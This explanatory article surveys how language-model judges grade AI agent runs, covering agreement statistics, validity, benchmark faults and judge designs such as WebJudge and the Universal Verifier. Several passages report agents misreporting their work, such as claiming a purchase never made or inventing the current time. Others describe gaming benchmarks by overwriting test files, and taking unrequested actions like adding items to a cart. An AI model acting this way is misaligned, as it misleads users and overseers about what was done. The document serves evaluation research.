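# Language-model judges as evaluators of AI agents: how they work and how well they have been validated

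## What is graded and how agreement is measured

An AI agent is a large language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools or operating software. Agents browse websites, operate phones, write code and change customer records. Researchers evaluate an agent on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with some way of deciding which attempts succeeded. For a long time, either people reviewed each attempt or code written for each task checked it. Increasingly, a second language model, called the judge, reads the task and the record of the run and returns a verdict or a score.

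A run's trajectory records what the agent saw, said and did at each step, and how the run ended. Some developers call it a transcript or a trace. Judges now produce many of the success rates that developers publish for their agents, so it matters how often the judges are right and which kinds of runs they misjudge.

### A run that stops at the cart

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) contains 910 tasks on self-hosted copies of a shop, a forum and a classifieds site. One task asks the agent to buy cereal. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of web-agent trajectories with human labels, includes a run that a judge marked as successful even though the agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped without buying it.

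A simplified record of such a run, with invented details, looks like this:

| Step | What the agent sees | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop's home page | Types "cereal" into the search box |
| 2 | Search results with pictures | Clicks the product that fits the request |
| 3 | The product page | Clicks "Add to Cart" |
| 4 | The cart, with one item and a checkout button | Stops, with the message "I have bought the cereal" |

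In a real trajectory, the agent receives a screenshot or a structured text version of the page at each step, often writes out some reasoning, and then issues one action from a short list (click, type, scroll, stop). Trajectories can be very long. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), runs by OpenAI's web agent Operator often exceeded 100 screenshots.

A person who reads the four steps will conclude that the agent failed, because the user wanted to buy cereal and no order exists. This conclusion depends on the instruction as much as on the trajectory. Some shopping tasks for phone agents require only that the agent put a product in the cart, while others add "then select checkout". An agent that stops at the cart completes only the first kind of task.

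A programmatic check is fixed code that decides whether a run succeeded, and it ignores most of the trajectory. For a similar task, buying the cheapest red blanket in a category, Koh and colleagues wrote a check that opens the page of the shop account's latest order and searches it for the blanket's product code and the word "Red". If both are there, the run scores 1, otherwise 0. The agent's last message does not affect the score. The same kind of check would fail the cereal run, because the latest order does not contain the cereal. But a check that only searches for required text will also pass an order that contains the right blanket and a set of curtains the user did not ask for.

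A judge grades an agent from the record of its run. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave their web judge the user's request, the list of the agent's actions, the agent's reply and the final state of the page. The judge wrote out its reasoning, then gave a verdict of "success" or "failure". In the cereal run, this record would be enough to show the failure, since the list of actions contains no checkout and the last page is still the cart. But the judge would have to detect the missing checkout even though the cart shows the right product and the agent's message reports a purchase. For a judging method that relied on the agent's final response, Xue and colleagues traced many wrongly passed runs to false statements in that response.

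A trajectory may also lack some facts the judge needs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, when success depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A confirmation page is good evidence of an order but doesn't prove that the order exists. An evidence-gathering judge, which the literature calls "Agent-as-a-Judge", can open files, run checks or operate the environment before it decides, so it could look up the order. Judges also differ in their backbone (the language model they run on), in whether they receive a reference answer (the expected result or sequence of actions), and in whether they use a rubric (a list of criteria scored separately before the scores are combined).

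### Outcome and process

The discussion so far has been about the outcome, which is whether the agent reached the user's goal. Process is how well and how properly the agent worked along the way. In a second cereal run, the agent might place the order, but only after clicking the same dead link six times and signing the user up for a newsletter. The outcome would be a success, but the process would be poor. *AgentRewardBench* has annotators label success, side effects and repetition separately.

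Anthropic advises developers to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee, and a test that requires one sequence of steps will fail them unfairly. This seems right for a task like buying cereal, but it is less obviously right when the rules concern the steps themselves. For example, Anthropic's sketch of a test for a customer-service agent requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and keep the refund to 100 dollars or less. A grader has to look at the steps to detect a skipped identity check, because an agent that skips it can leave the same "refund processed" entry in the database as one that follows the rules.

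A judge's grading of outcomes and its grading of process therefore need separate validation. A judge that recognises completed purchases may still be bad at noticing unwanted newsletter sign-ups, so its measured accuracy on the first task is no evidence of its accuracy on the second.

### From chat replies to web agents

The practice began with chatbots. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, showed GPT-4 a question with two chatbots' answers and asked which was better. Its choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. In the expert part of the study, agreement was 85% when ties were left out, compared with 81% between two humans and 50% for random choice. With ties included, it was 66%, compared with 33% for random choice. Judges of web agents followed in 2024. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, gave screenshots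 and the agent's answer to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and found 85.3% agreement with human labels. Pan and colleagues reported between 74.4% and 92.9% for their judges of web and Android agents. Newer models have since replaced all of these judges, but researchers still sum up a judge in one agreement percentage. This measure fits agents less well than chatbots. Zheng and colleagues wanted to predict human preferences, but whether an agent has ordered cereal does not depend on anyone's preference.

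### Counting right and wrong verdicts

An invented example shows what an agreement percentage leaves out. An agent attempts 100 tasks, careful human reviewers determine which attempts succeeded, and a judge grades the same attempts.

| | Run succeeded | Run failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 27 | 14 | 41 |
| Judge failed it | 3 | 56 | 59 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The 14 failed runs that the judge passed are false positives, and the cereal run would be one of them. The 3 successful runs that it failed are false negatives. Four common measures come straight from the table:

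- **Accuracy** is the share of all verdicts that are right: (27 + 56) / 100 = 83%. Many studies call this figure agreement.
- **Precision** is the share of passed runs that truly succeeded: 27 / 41 = 66%.
- **Recall** is the share of true successes that the judge passed: 27 / 30 = 90%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of failed runs that the judge passed: 14 / 70 = 20%.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to mix up, since the same 14 runs lower the one and raise the other. They have different denominators. A third of this judge's passes are wrong, although it passes only a fifth of the failures. (Some studies of judges treat a fault in a run, and not a success, as the thing to detect. Precision and recall then refer to faults.)

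A benchmark that relied on this judge would report a success rate of 41% when the true rate is 30%, because false positives outnumber false negatives by 11 runs. A reader could not infer this overestimate from the judge's 83% accuracy. Xue and colleagues found a very similar gap in their tests. Human reviewers found that Browser Use, an open-source web agent, had succeeded on 30.0% of tasks. A judge running on GPT-4o put the rate at 40.1%, while agreeing with the reviewers on 81.4% of runs. With o4-mini, the same judging method agreed with them on 89.3% of runs and put the rate at 26.0%, an underestimate. Errors like these can also change the order of agents in a ranking. An evaluator who knows a judge's recall and false positive rate can partly correct for these errors.

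The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Suppose a stricter judge grades the same 100 runs and also makes 17 mistakes, but fails 14 successful runs and passes only 3 failed ones. The last row of the next table shows the results for a grader that fails all the runs without examining any of them.

| Grader | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Reported success rate |
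|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in the example | 83% | 66% | 90% | 20% | 41% |
| Stricter judge | 83% | 84% | 53% | 4% | 19% |
| Grader that fails every run | 70% | undefined | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two judges are equally accurate, but one yields more than twice the success rate of the other. The third grader is right 70% of the time because 70 of the runs happen to be failures.

This last problem also occurs in practice. The best judge that Pan and colleagues tried on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks with a programmatic check for each, matched the checks on 82.1% of runs. The agent under test succeeded on only about 15% of those tasks, so a grader that failed every run would have matched them on about 85%. But accuracy was a poor measure of what the judges could do. When Pan and colleagues used one of them to choose which tasks the agent should attempt again, the agent's success rate rose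 by 29% in relative terms. A grader that fails every run cannot single out the tasks that need another attempt.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It compares the agreement that two raters actually reached with the agreement they would reach if each handed out the same number of passes and failures at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

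In the first table, the judge passes 41% of runs and 30% truly succeed. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the true outcomes, the two would agree on a pass in 0.41 × 0.30 = 12.3% of runs and on a failure in 0.59 × 0.70 = 41.3%, for a chance agreement of 53.6%. They actually agree in 83% of runs, so kappa is (0.83 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536), or about 0.63. The judge's agreement is therefore a little under two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

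For the grader that fails every run, chance agreement is 0 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.70 = 70%. This equals its accuracy, so its kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give.

The WebVoyager paper reports both measures on 300 tasks. With only the last screenshot, the judge agreed with the human labels on 75.3% of runs, and kappa was 0.51. With all the screenshots, agreement rose to 85.3% and kappa to 0.70. About half of these runs were successes, so chance agreement is near 50% and each additional percentage point of agreement adds about 0.02 to kappa.

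A kappa of 0.70 falls within the range that a widely used scale calls "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80), but the scale's inventors offered no evidence for the cut-offs. Agreement between people is a better benchmark. The three annotators in *WebVoyager* had a kappa of 0.7 before they discussed their disagreements (in a version of the statistic for more than two raters), and the paper describes its judge as on a par with them. The comparison slightly favors the judge, because it was scored against labels the annotators had already reconciled, while the annotators were scored against each other's initial labels. In *AgentRewardBench*, annotators agreed on success in 89.3% of cases. When people disagree that often, some of a judge's apparent mistakes will be errors in the labels or disagreements over tasks whose right answer is debatable.

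Kappa does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, and it changes with the difficulty of the benchmark. Suppose the judge from the first table keeps its recall of 90% and its false positive rate of 20%, but the tasks get harder and only 10 runs in 100 succeed. It will pass 9 of the successes and 18 of the 90 failures. Accuracy falls only from 83% to 81%, but precision halves to 33% and kappa drops to 0.40. Recall and the false positive rate, reported together, are therefore more informative than any single number, and a reader who also knows the true success rate can calculate accuracy, precision and kappa from them.

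### Reliability and validity

All of these measures compare a judge with some outside standard, so they test validity, which is whether the judge measures what it is supposed to measure. Running a judge twice to see whether it gives the same verdict is much easier, but it tests only reliability, which is whether a measurement repeats. The grader that fails every run is perfectly reliable but has no validity.

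Xue and colleagues report a less extreme case. They ran their GPT-4o judge three times over the trajectories of six agents, and the success rates had an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Yet the judge's published success rates were too high for all six agents, by 7.8 points on average, an error that another run would not have corrected.

Two papers from 2026 suggest the problem is general among language-model judges. One of them, *Reliability without Validity*, reports that judges with high test–retest reliability often have a severe position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. A biased judge can be reliable because, if it always picks the first answer, it gives the same verdict every time it gets the same prompt. This bias doesn't arise when a judge grades one agent run at a time, but such a judge can still be consistently wrong in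 other ways, for instance by always accepting the agent's closing message as true.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into a two-part test. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the thing being measured unchanged, and change its verdict when a minimal edit alters that thing. For the cereal task, rewording the agent's last message should make no difference, while deleting the click that places the order should turn a pass into a fail. Chen and colleagues compared seven judges on both parts. Among judgments with high stability, the score was 0.945 for keeping the verdict and 0.319 for responding to real changes.

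They also found that agreement with human labels is weaker evidence than it looks. A simple model that used only surface features of the answers, such as length and format, reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections, including 67.4% of the human votes that Zheng and colleagues gathered for MT-bench. A good part of a judge's agreement score could come from the same features.

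Pan and colleagues read a sample of their judges' correct verdicts and found faulty reasoning in about 10% of them. In one case, the agent had to add up what a customer had spent on food, but it included orders that were not food. The judge correctly failed the run but gave the wrong reason, that the agent had not added up the prices.

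## Why agent benchmarks use language-model judges

Benchmark designers accept errors like these because the other ways of grading agents have errors and other drawbacks of their own. Programmatic checks take engineering work for each task and break when software changes. Human reviewers are slow and expensive. For many agents that companies have deployed, nobody has a reference answer to compare the results with.

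### The cost of programmatic checks

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on phone-assistant tasks, such as sending a message or setting a reminder, and grades them with code. Two in-house experts created the 1,032 scenarios by hand. One wrote each scenario and the events that the code should look for, and the other played the agent to confirm that the checks worked. The scenarios cover 34 tools, and a team that wants to test agents on a new app has to do the same work again.

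*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason benchmarks for phone agents increasingly use judges. Its trajectories come from six such benchmarks. Three (AndroidWorld, B-MoCA and AndroidLab) use code to decide whether the agent succeeded, and the other three (SPA-Bench, A3 and AndroidArena) use a language model for at least part of that decision.

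A check can also reject a correct answer that takes a form the check's author did not foresee. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent turns a question into a database query and code compares the query's results with those of a reference query. One question asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, a sensible query could return both or only one, and the check rejects whichever result differs from the reference. For web agents, *AgentRewardBench* found that rule-based checks tend to understate success rates. For coding agents, *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) argues that a benchmark built on unit tests, the small programs that test pieces of code, can measure only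 what a test can execute.

Benchmarks on live websites also need maintenance because the sites change. When Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, they first sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference trajectories. A task that the website no longer supports is unusable with any grader. But when only the recorded route is out of date, code that looks for particular pages or buttons will mark a successful run as a failure, while a language-model judge can accept the new route.

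OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, had the same problem. Many of its browser checks look up elements by their label or position in a page's code, and Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. They estimated that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points. That figure is best read as an upper limit, because the broken tasks make up 28% of the section and the agent would have had to pass all of them to lose that much.

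Designers can avoid the problem by hosting copies of websites or by choosing only questions whose answers never change. AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, does the latter. Xue and colleagues point out that relying on fixed answers excludes tasks that need current information and tasks, such as placing an order, that have no answer to compare.

### Human grading and missing reference answers

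Human reviewers can accept an unexpected route or an oddly worded answer, but they have to look at every run. Xue and colleagues had at least two people label each run by six agents on 300 tasks, with a third person to settle disagreements. That required at least 3,600 reviews, and each additional agent would require at least 600 more. This is impractical for larger benchmarks. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 42 models in 9,218 runs. Reviewing each run once, at ten minutes per run, would take more than 1,500 hours.

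A judge can read an agent's run at low cost. The simplest judge that Wang and colleagues tested used about 3,500 tokens (the units in which models process text and images) per phone-agent run. More elaborate judges used five or six times as many, and judges that gather their own evidence have further costs. The low cost also matters for training, because developers increasingly use judges' verdicts on runs as the reward in reinforcement learning, which needs far more verdicts than a benchmark does.

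Outside benchmarks, teams often have nothing to check an agent's work against. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents in production or pilot use. Coding agents were a rare case where feedback came quickly, from compilers and test suites. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the agent. In regulated fields, collecting and labeling the data for a benchmark had taken months.

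In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) likewise say that reference answers are commonly missing in deployment. They add that this makes judging much harder, because the judge must infer from the request and the tool descriptions what a correct run would have looked like. The lack of a reference answer is therefore a strong reason to want a judge, but also a reason to trust it less.

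### How common judges are

The best-known figures on deployed agents come from the survey that accompanied those 20 interviews. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues received 306 responses, of which 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use. Only 31 of these answered the question about evaluation methods. Respondents could choose several:

| Method | Share of the 31 respondents |
|---|---|
| Human checking | 74% |
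| Language-model judge | 52% |
| Rule-based checks | 42% |

The paper's summary reports that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several answers, so the question cannot show which method they primarily depended on. The sample is also small. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way on the 52%. The researchers instead recruited respondents through events linked to Berkeley, an online course and professional networks, between July and October 2025. They present the results as qualitative evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each method is.

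The answers also don't show how much authority these judges have. In the survey, 39% of respondents combined a judge with human checking, as did every interviewed team that used a judge. At two of those teams, the judge rates its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the others. In benchmarks, by contrast, the judge's decision is usually final. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, also found that teams rely on people. They want automated evaluation but still depend heavily on developers' intuition, user feedback and expert assessments. The study draws on practitioners' accounts of their own work, which can explain why teams hesitate to automate but cannot establish how many hesitate.

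Zhu and colleagues collected 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won awards at academic conferences. Only two used a judge. WebVoyager relied on one entirely, while WebArena combined one with text matching and checks of the website's state. This is fewer than talk of a general move to judges would suggest, but eight of the 17 benchmarks test software engineering, where tests are easy to come by. A list of benchmarks that companies already cite will also miss recent ones.

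By 2026, benchmarks used a wider range of evaluation methods. *Work Agents* (2026), a review of agents for professional work, describes rules, judges and evidence-gathering judges as the main automated methods and finds that benchmarks often combine them. BankerToolBench, for example, gives its evidence-gathering judge the same tools as the agent, so the judge can run code to test the formulas in a spreadsheet. The review shows that judges are an established method in this area, but its examples are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the share of benchmarks that use judges.

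These figures are not evidence that judges are accurate, because low cost and the lack of alternatives would make even a mediocre judge popular. Wang and colleagues complain that researchers choose a benchmark, adopt the judge that comes with it and report the results without questioning the evaluation. If they are right, one judge's errors can affect many papers, and each new paper will make the judge look better established.

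### The case against judges

In 2024, Lu and colleagues objected to ToolEval, an earlier benchmark, relying solely on a language model to decide which runs passed. They argued that this "raises questions to its reliability and interpretability". A low score from a judge may not show where the run went wrong, and producing the score requires a second model.

*ToolSandbox* instead uses milestones, which are events that must happen in a run, and minefields, which are events that must not. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message but the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

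1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent calls the message tool with the right arguments, after both of these.
4. The message database contains a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text.

The code compares every turn of the run with every milestone and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. It then finds the assignment of turns to milestones that has the highest average similarity while respecting the required order. This average is the milestone score. The code scores minefields in the same way, and the two combine as follows:

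final score = milestone score × (1 if the minefield score is 0, otherwise 0)

A single forbidden event, called a minefield, reduces the agent's score to zero regardless of what else it did. In one scenario, the agent has to calculate a length of time but has no tool that gives the current time. GPT-4 made up the current time and called the calculation tool anyway. That call was a minefield, so GPT-4 scored zero.

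This method has clear advantages over a judge's overall verdict because it gives partial credit for identifiable steps, accepts several routes, and detects some misconduct that leaves no mark on the final state. But minefields catch only the misconduct that the scenario's author anticipated. The method also still relies on a language model, since GPT-4o plays the user, and the researchers found that it made mistakes in about 8% of conversations. *ToolSandbox* doesn't measure how often judges go wrong. As Verma and colleagues observe, it questions the reliability of judges but replaces them instead of studying their failures.

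*DataClawEval* (2026), a benchmark for data-engineering agents, goes further and calls rule-based grading "irreplaceable". Its developers gave two models, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the scoring criteria for each of 100 cases and had them grade the work of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, three times per output. They attribute the judges' failures to the judges reading only text, whereas the benchmark's scripts run each output against a live database and compare the results row by row. This is a good argument for running the agent's code whenever possible, but a weaker one against all judges, because an evidence-gathering judge could run the code too. The comparison also treats the scripts' scores as correct, so any script error would count as an error by the judges.

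Grading scripts contain errors, and the checklist that Zhu and colleagues published for benchmark developers covers both scripts and judges. It distinguishes task validity (an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test) from outcome validity (the grader passes a run if and only if the run succeeded). Two of its items concern judges. Developers should have evidence of the judge's accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people, and they should design the judge to resist manipulation by the agent. They should also report how much any unavoidable fault affects the scores.

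Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found that seven had faults in outcome validity. WebArena was the only one of the ten with a judge. One of its tasks asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53. The judge also accepted empty replies on tasks where the correct response was that no answer exists. Together with loose text matching, these faults inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. Zhu and colleagues contradict themselves on whether WebArena's developers had validated their judge. They write in the main text that the developers had not, but in the detailed assessment they credit them with measuring its accuracy.

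The worst faults were in benchmarks graded by code:

- In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, some requests are impossible to grant, and the check passes any run that leaves the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o.
- In SWE-Lancer, a software-engineering benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving any task.
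- In KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, weak tests inflated the rate of correct solutions by about 31 percentage points.

These results show that code needs validation too, but not that it is a worse grader than a language model, because only one of the ten benchmarks used a judge. One practical advantage of code is that a developer can usually find the faulty line in a script and fix it.

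### Hybrid grading

Many recent benchmarks use code wherever it can check the result and a language-model judge for the rest. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests people and agents working together, and *AgencyBench* (2026), which tests agents on very long tasks, both follow this rule explicitly. The table includes two more benchmarks described in *Work Agents*.

| Benchmark | What code grades | What a judge grades |
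|---|---|---|
| *HAS-Bench* | State of the environment, deliveries, protected actions | Outcomes expressed in ordinary language, quality of the interaction |
| *AgencyBench* | Tool calls, results of optimization, required files | Look of games, layout of web pages |
| WildClawBench | Fixed results, side effects | Reports and images |
| CRMArena-Pro | Answers, by exact match | Awareness of confidentiality |

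Code can check some aspects of safety, but others need a judge. *HAS-Bench* can determine from its records whether an agent took a protected action. But whether an agent recognized that a customer's question was confidential depends on what it wrote, and there are too many possible wordings for exact matching to work. Hybrid grading reduces the engineering for each task, but someone still has to write the coded part.

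The way the two parts combine also matters. Liu and colleagues assign each task in *OmniStepBench* to code, a judge or both. If both are used, the score is a weighted sum:

score = w × code score + (1 − w) × judge score

Suppose a benchmark adds an agent's scores for booking a flight and for writing the traveler a summary, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. An agent that books nothing but writes a convincing summary could still score 0.4. If the benchmark multiplied the two scores, as *ToolSandbox* does with its minefields, the same run would score 0. Adding the scores gives credit for partial work, but it also lets a judge reward an agent for describing work it didn't do.

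In pilot runs, Liu and colleagues saw their judge give credit for empty outputs and for runs without the required files, so they added an audit. Fixed rules flag suspicious positive scores, and a second judge from a different model family examines the task, the trajectory and the files. If it finds the score unsupported, the score becomes zero. The audit set 143 scores to zero, 86 of them from runs in which the agent was stuck in a loop. The total number of unsupported scores may be higher, because the second judge examined only the positive scores that the rules had flagged.

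## How a judge turns a trajectory into a verdict

A judge's designers determine much of what it can get right or wrong. They decide which parts of the trajectory it sees, how to shorten a run that is too long, whether to supply a reference answer or a rubric, and how to combine findings about parts of the task into one result. Three designs illustrate the options: a single prompt of the kind researchers introduced in 2024, the three-stage WebJudge (2025), and Microsoft's Universal Verifier (2026), which can make dozens of model calls for one run.

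### What the judge sees

The parts of a trajectory provide different evidence. The list of actions shows what the agent tried to do, but a recorded click on "Place order" doesn't show that the order went through. Screenshots show visible effects, but often not whether a file was saved. The agent's closing message may contain the answer the user wanted, but it may also include false claims.

The judge that He and colleagues built for WebVoyager receives screenshots and the agent's closing message but no list of actions. WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, receives the list of actions but not the closing message. They left the message out because some agents don't write one and because false statements in it mislead judges. As a result, if the user asks for a price and the agent reports it only in the closing message, WebJudge can check whether the agent opened the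 right page but not whether it reported the right price.

A compromise is to show the judge the agent's final message without accepting it as proof. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of how desktop agents recover from errors, takes this approach. Its judge treats the log of messages and actions as the main evidence and screenshots as support, and gives no credit for a claim that appears only in the final message. All these judges work from a finished record, unlike judges that gather their own evidence, such as the evaluator in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026).

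Many tasks have no stable reference answer to give the judge. When He and colleagues wrote answers for their 643 tasks, they could list every acceptable answer for only 22.3% of them. For the rest they recorded "possible" answers, because those tasks were open-ended, had too many correct answers to list, or depended on changing information such as flight prices.

Reference actions are even more restrictive. Android-in-the-Wild is a collection of human demonstrations on phones, and its usual metric scores an agent on whether it predicts the demonstrator's next action. Pan and colleagues criticize this metric because it penalizes other valid routes. None of the three designs below needs a reference answer or reference actions.

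### A single prompt

The simplest judge makes one call to a model. Pan and colleagues gave the model the request, the list of actions and only the last screenshot, because including earlier screenshots had shown no benefit in preliminary tests. They attributed this to the trouble models of the time had with long inputs.

Pan and colleagues also tried splitting the work between two models. One described the screenshot in words, and the other, a text-only model, judged the run from that description. They did not show the user's request to the describing model, because when it knew the request, it was more likely to describe details that would have been relevant but were not on the screen.

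The last screenshot is often enough to judge a task such as switching on a phone setting. It is less useful when the task is to book the cheapest hotel, because the booking page may not show the prices of the other hotels. It can also mislead a judge if the agent finished the task and then moved to another page.

Wang and colleagues built a 2026 version that covers the whole run. Their prompt lists the steps in order, with each sampled screenshot right after its action. If a run has more than 48 screenshots, the program picks 48 at even intervals, including the first and last, and it shrinks large images to 600 pixels on the longer side. They instruct the judge to consider the result and not how the agent reached it, to pass a run if the agent completed the task midway and no later step undid it, and to ignore mistakes that the agent corrected. The judge answers with a 1 or a 0, a confidence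 level and a short reason.

Sampling at even intervals could miss a confirmation message that appears for only one step, so Wang and colleagues tested a sampler that favors screenshots around informative actions, such as typing text or switching apps. Only 12 of their 931 phone runs exceeded the limit of 48 screenshots, so they repeated the comparison with a limit of eight. The two samplers then led to different verdicts on 57 runs, and neither was clearly better. This is reassuring for short phone tasks, but a limit of 48 would discard over half the screenshots from an Operator web run that has more than 100.

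The same study also varied the number of screenshots while keeping the total number of pixels fixed. The judge did about equally well with 12 larger images and 48 smaller ones, but worse with 192 tiny ones, presumably because it could no longer read them.

### WebJudge

WebJudge selects screenshots by their content. Xue and colleagues designed it to avoid two problems: a judge that sees only the last screen misses intermediate steps, and a judge that sees every screen of a long run has too much to process. Suppose the task is to buy the cheapest red blanket in a shop. WebJudge proceeds in three stages (the scores here are invented):

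1. **Key points.** A model lists the requirements that the task states explicitly and adds none of its own. Here they are a red blanket, the lowest price and a completed purchase.
2. **Key screenshots.** The model looks at each screenshot separately, describes it, and scores from 1 to 5 how necessary its content is for the task. The shop's home page might get a 1, and the results sorted by price and the order confirmation a 5 each. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that score 3 or more.
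3. **Verdict.** The model receives the task, the key points, the full list of actions, and the selected screenshots with the notes on them. It writes out its reasoning and answers "success" or "failure".

A run with *n* screenshots therefore requires *n* + 2 calls. When Wang and colleagues adapted WebJudge to phone runs, it used about 70,700 tokens per run, 20 times as many as their single prompt, and matched human labels no better. Xue and colleagues trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to score the screenshots so that only two calls go to a larger model. Scoring mistakes are hard to repair with either model, because the model that gives the verdict never sees the discarded screenshots.

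The verdict prompt for Online-Mind2Web also contains strict rules about search filters. If the user wants items between $25 and $200 and the agent sets the filter to $0–$200, the run fails. Words such as "cheapest" require the agent to use the site's sort function, unless the page already displays all the available items. These rules make sense for tasks that ask for a filtered list, since a filter that is too wide lets in the wrong items. But they make the judge grade the agent's process, when the verdict is supposed to be about the outcome. An agent that bought the cheapest blanket after comparing several pages of prices without sorting them could fail. WebJudge's general-purpose prompt goes further in one respect by telling the judge to fail runs in which the agent loops through actions without making progress.

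### The Universal Verifier

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a judge that reports process and outcome separately. One of their examples is a task to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. The Universal Verifier handles such a run as follows:

1. **Write the rubric.** A model sees the task but not the run, and it writes a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. For the face wash, the criteria are to identify the product, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the "critical point", the last step before the agent would need the user's permission.
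2. **Score the text.** The model scores the criteria using only the record of the agent's actions, without screenshots.
3. **Match screenshots to criteria.** The model scores every screenshot against every criterion. In the example, the tenth screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the other two criteria, while the last one scored 0, 6 and 10. The verifier keeps the most relevant few for each criterion. In a tie it prefers later screenshots, which are more likely to show the current state.
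4. **Examine the evidence.** The model notes what the selected screenshots show about each criterion, and checks whether the rubric's assumptions about the website were correct.
5. **Rescore.** The model scores the rubric again with this visual evidence, which overrides anything the agent claimed. A difference between the two scorings is a sign that the agent may have made something up.
6. **Look for side effects.** A separate call searches the run for consequential actions that the user did not request.
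7. **Decide the outcome.** Another call decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
8. **Diagnose failures.** The model records where each failure occurred and assigns it to one of 24 types.

The verifier selects screenshots separately for each criterion, so those relevant to a minor requirement aren't passed over for those relevant to the main one. For a run with 47 screenshots and a rubric of three criteria, Rosset and colleagues counted 65 model calls: 3 to write the rubric, check it and score the text, 47 to match screenshots to criteria, 10 to examine the selected screenshots, and 5 for the remaining steps up to the outcome. WebJudge would need 49 for the same run. A smaller model can do the matching, and the calls for matching and examining screenshots can run in parallel. Users can also repeat the rescoring, side-effect and outcome steps several times and take the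 median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome.

The second scoring can catch errors that a person would easily miss. In one run, the agent had to report notable results for an image-captioning model. It opened the right paper but reported an improvement of 6.2% on one measure, while the abstract gives 2.8%.

The judge has to search for side effects because a rubric, like the minefields in *ToolSandbox*, covers only what its author anticipated. In another run, the user wanted only a comparison of shipping options for a car part, but the agent also added the part to the cart, which no criterion covered. Such side effects lower the process score according to their severity and almost always make the outcome a failure.

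The outcome step relies on assumptions about users. Rosset and colleagues assume that most people don't mind if an agent rounds $5.95 to $6 or books a table through a different website from the one they named, but do mind if it adds a warranty they didn't request. How to score an agent that stops at the critical point is a similar policy choice. The agent succeeds if it stops there without permission to continue, and fails if it had permission and stopped anyway. The face-wash rubric gives full marks for stopping before the purchase is final, although the user said to buy the product. A judge with this policy could pass a shopping run that someone who read the instruction more strictly would fail.

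### Process and outcome scores

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

Whether a criterion is applicable can depend on a condition in the task. One user asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, or confirmation that no flight was available. The rubric gave up to 2 points for running the right search, 7 for determining whether direct flights existed, and 4 for reporting the seat price if they did. There were direct flights, and the agent earned 2, 7 and 1 points, for a score of 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been none, the verifier would have dropped the price criterion from the numerator and denominator, and the same work on the other two would have scored 9/9.

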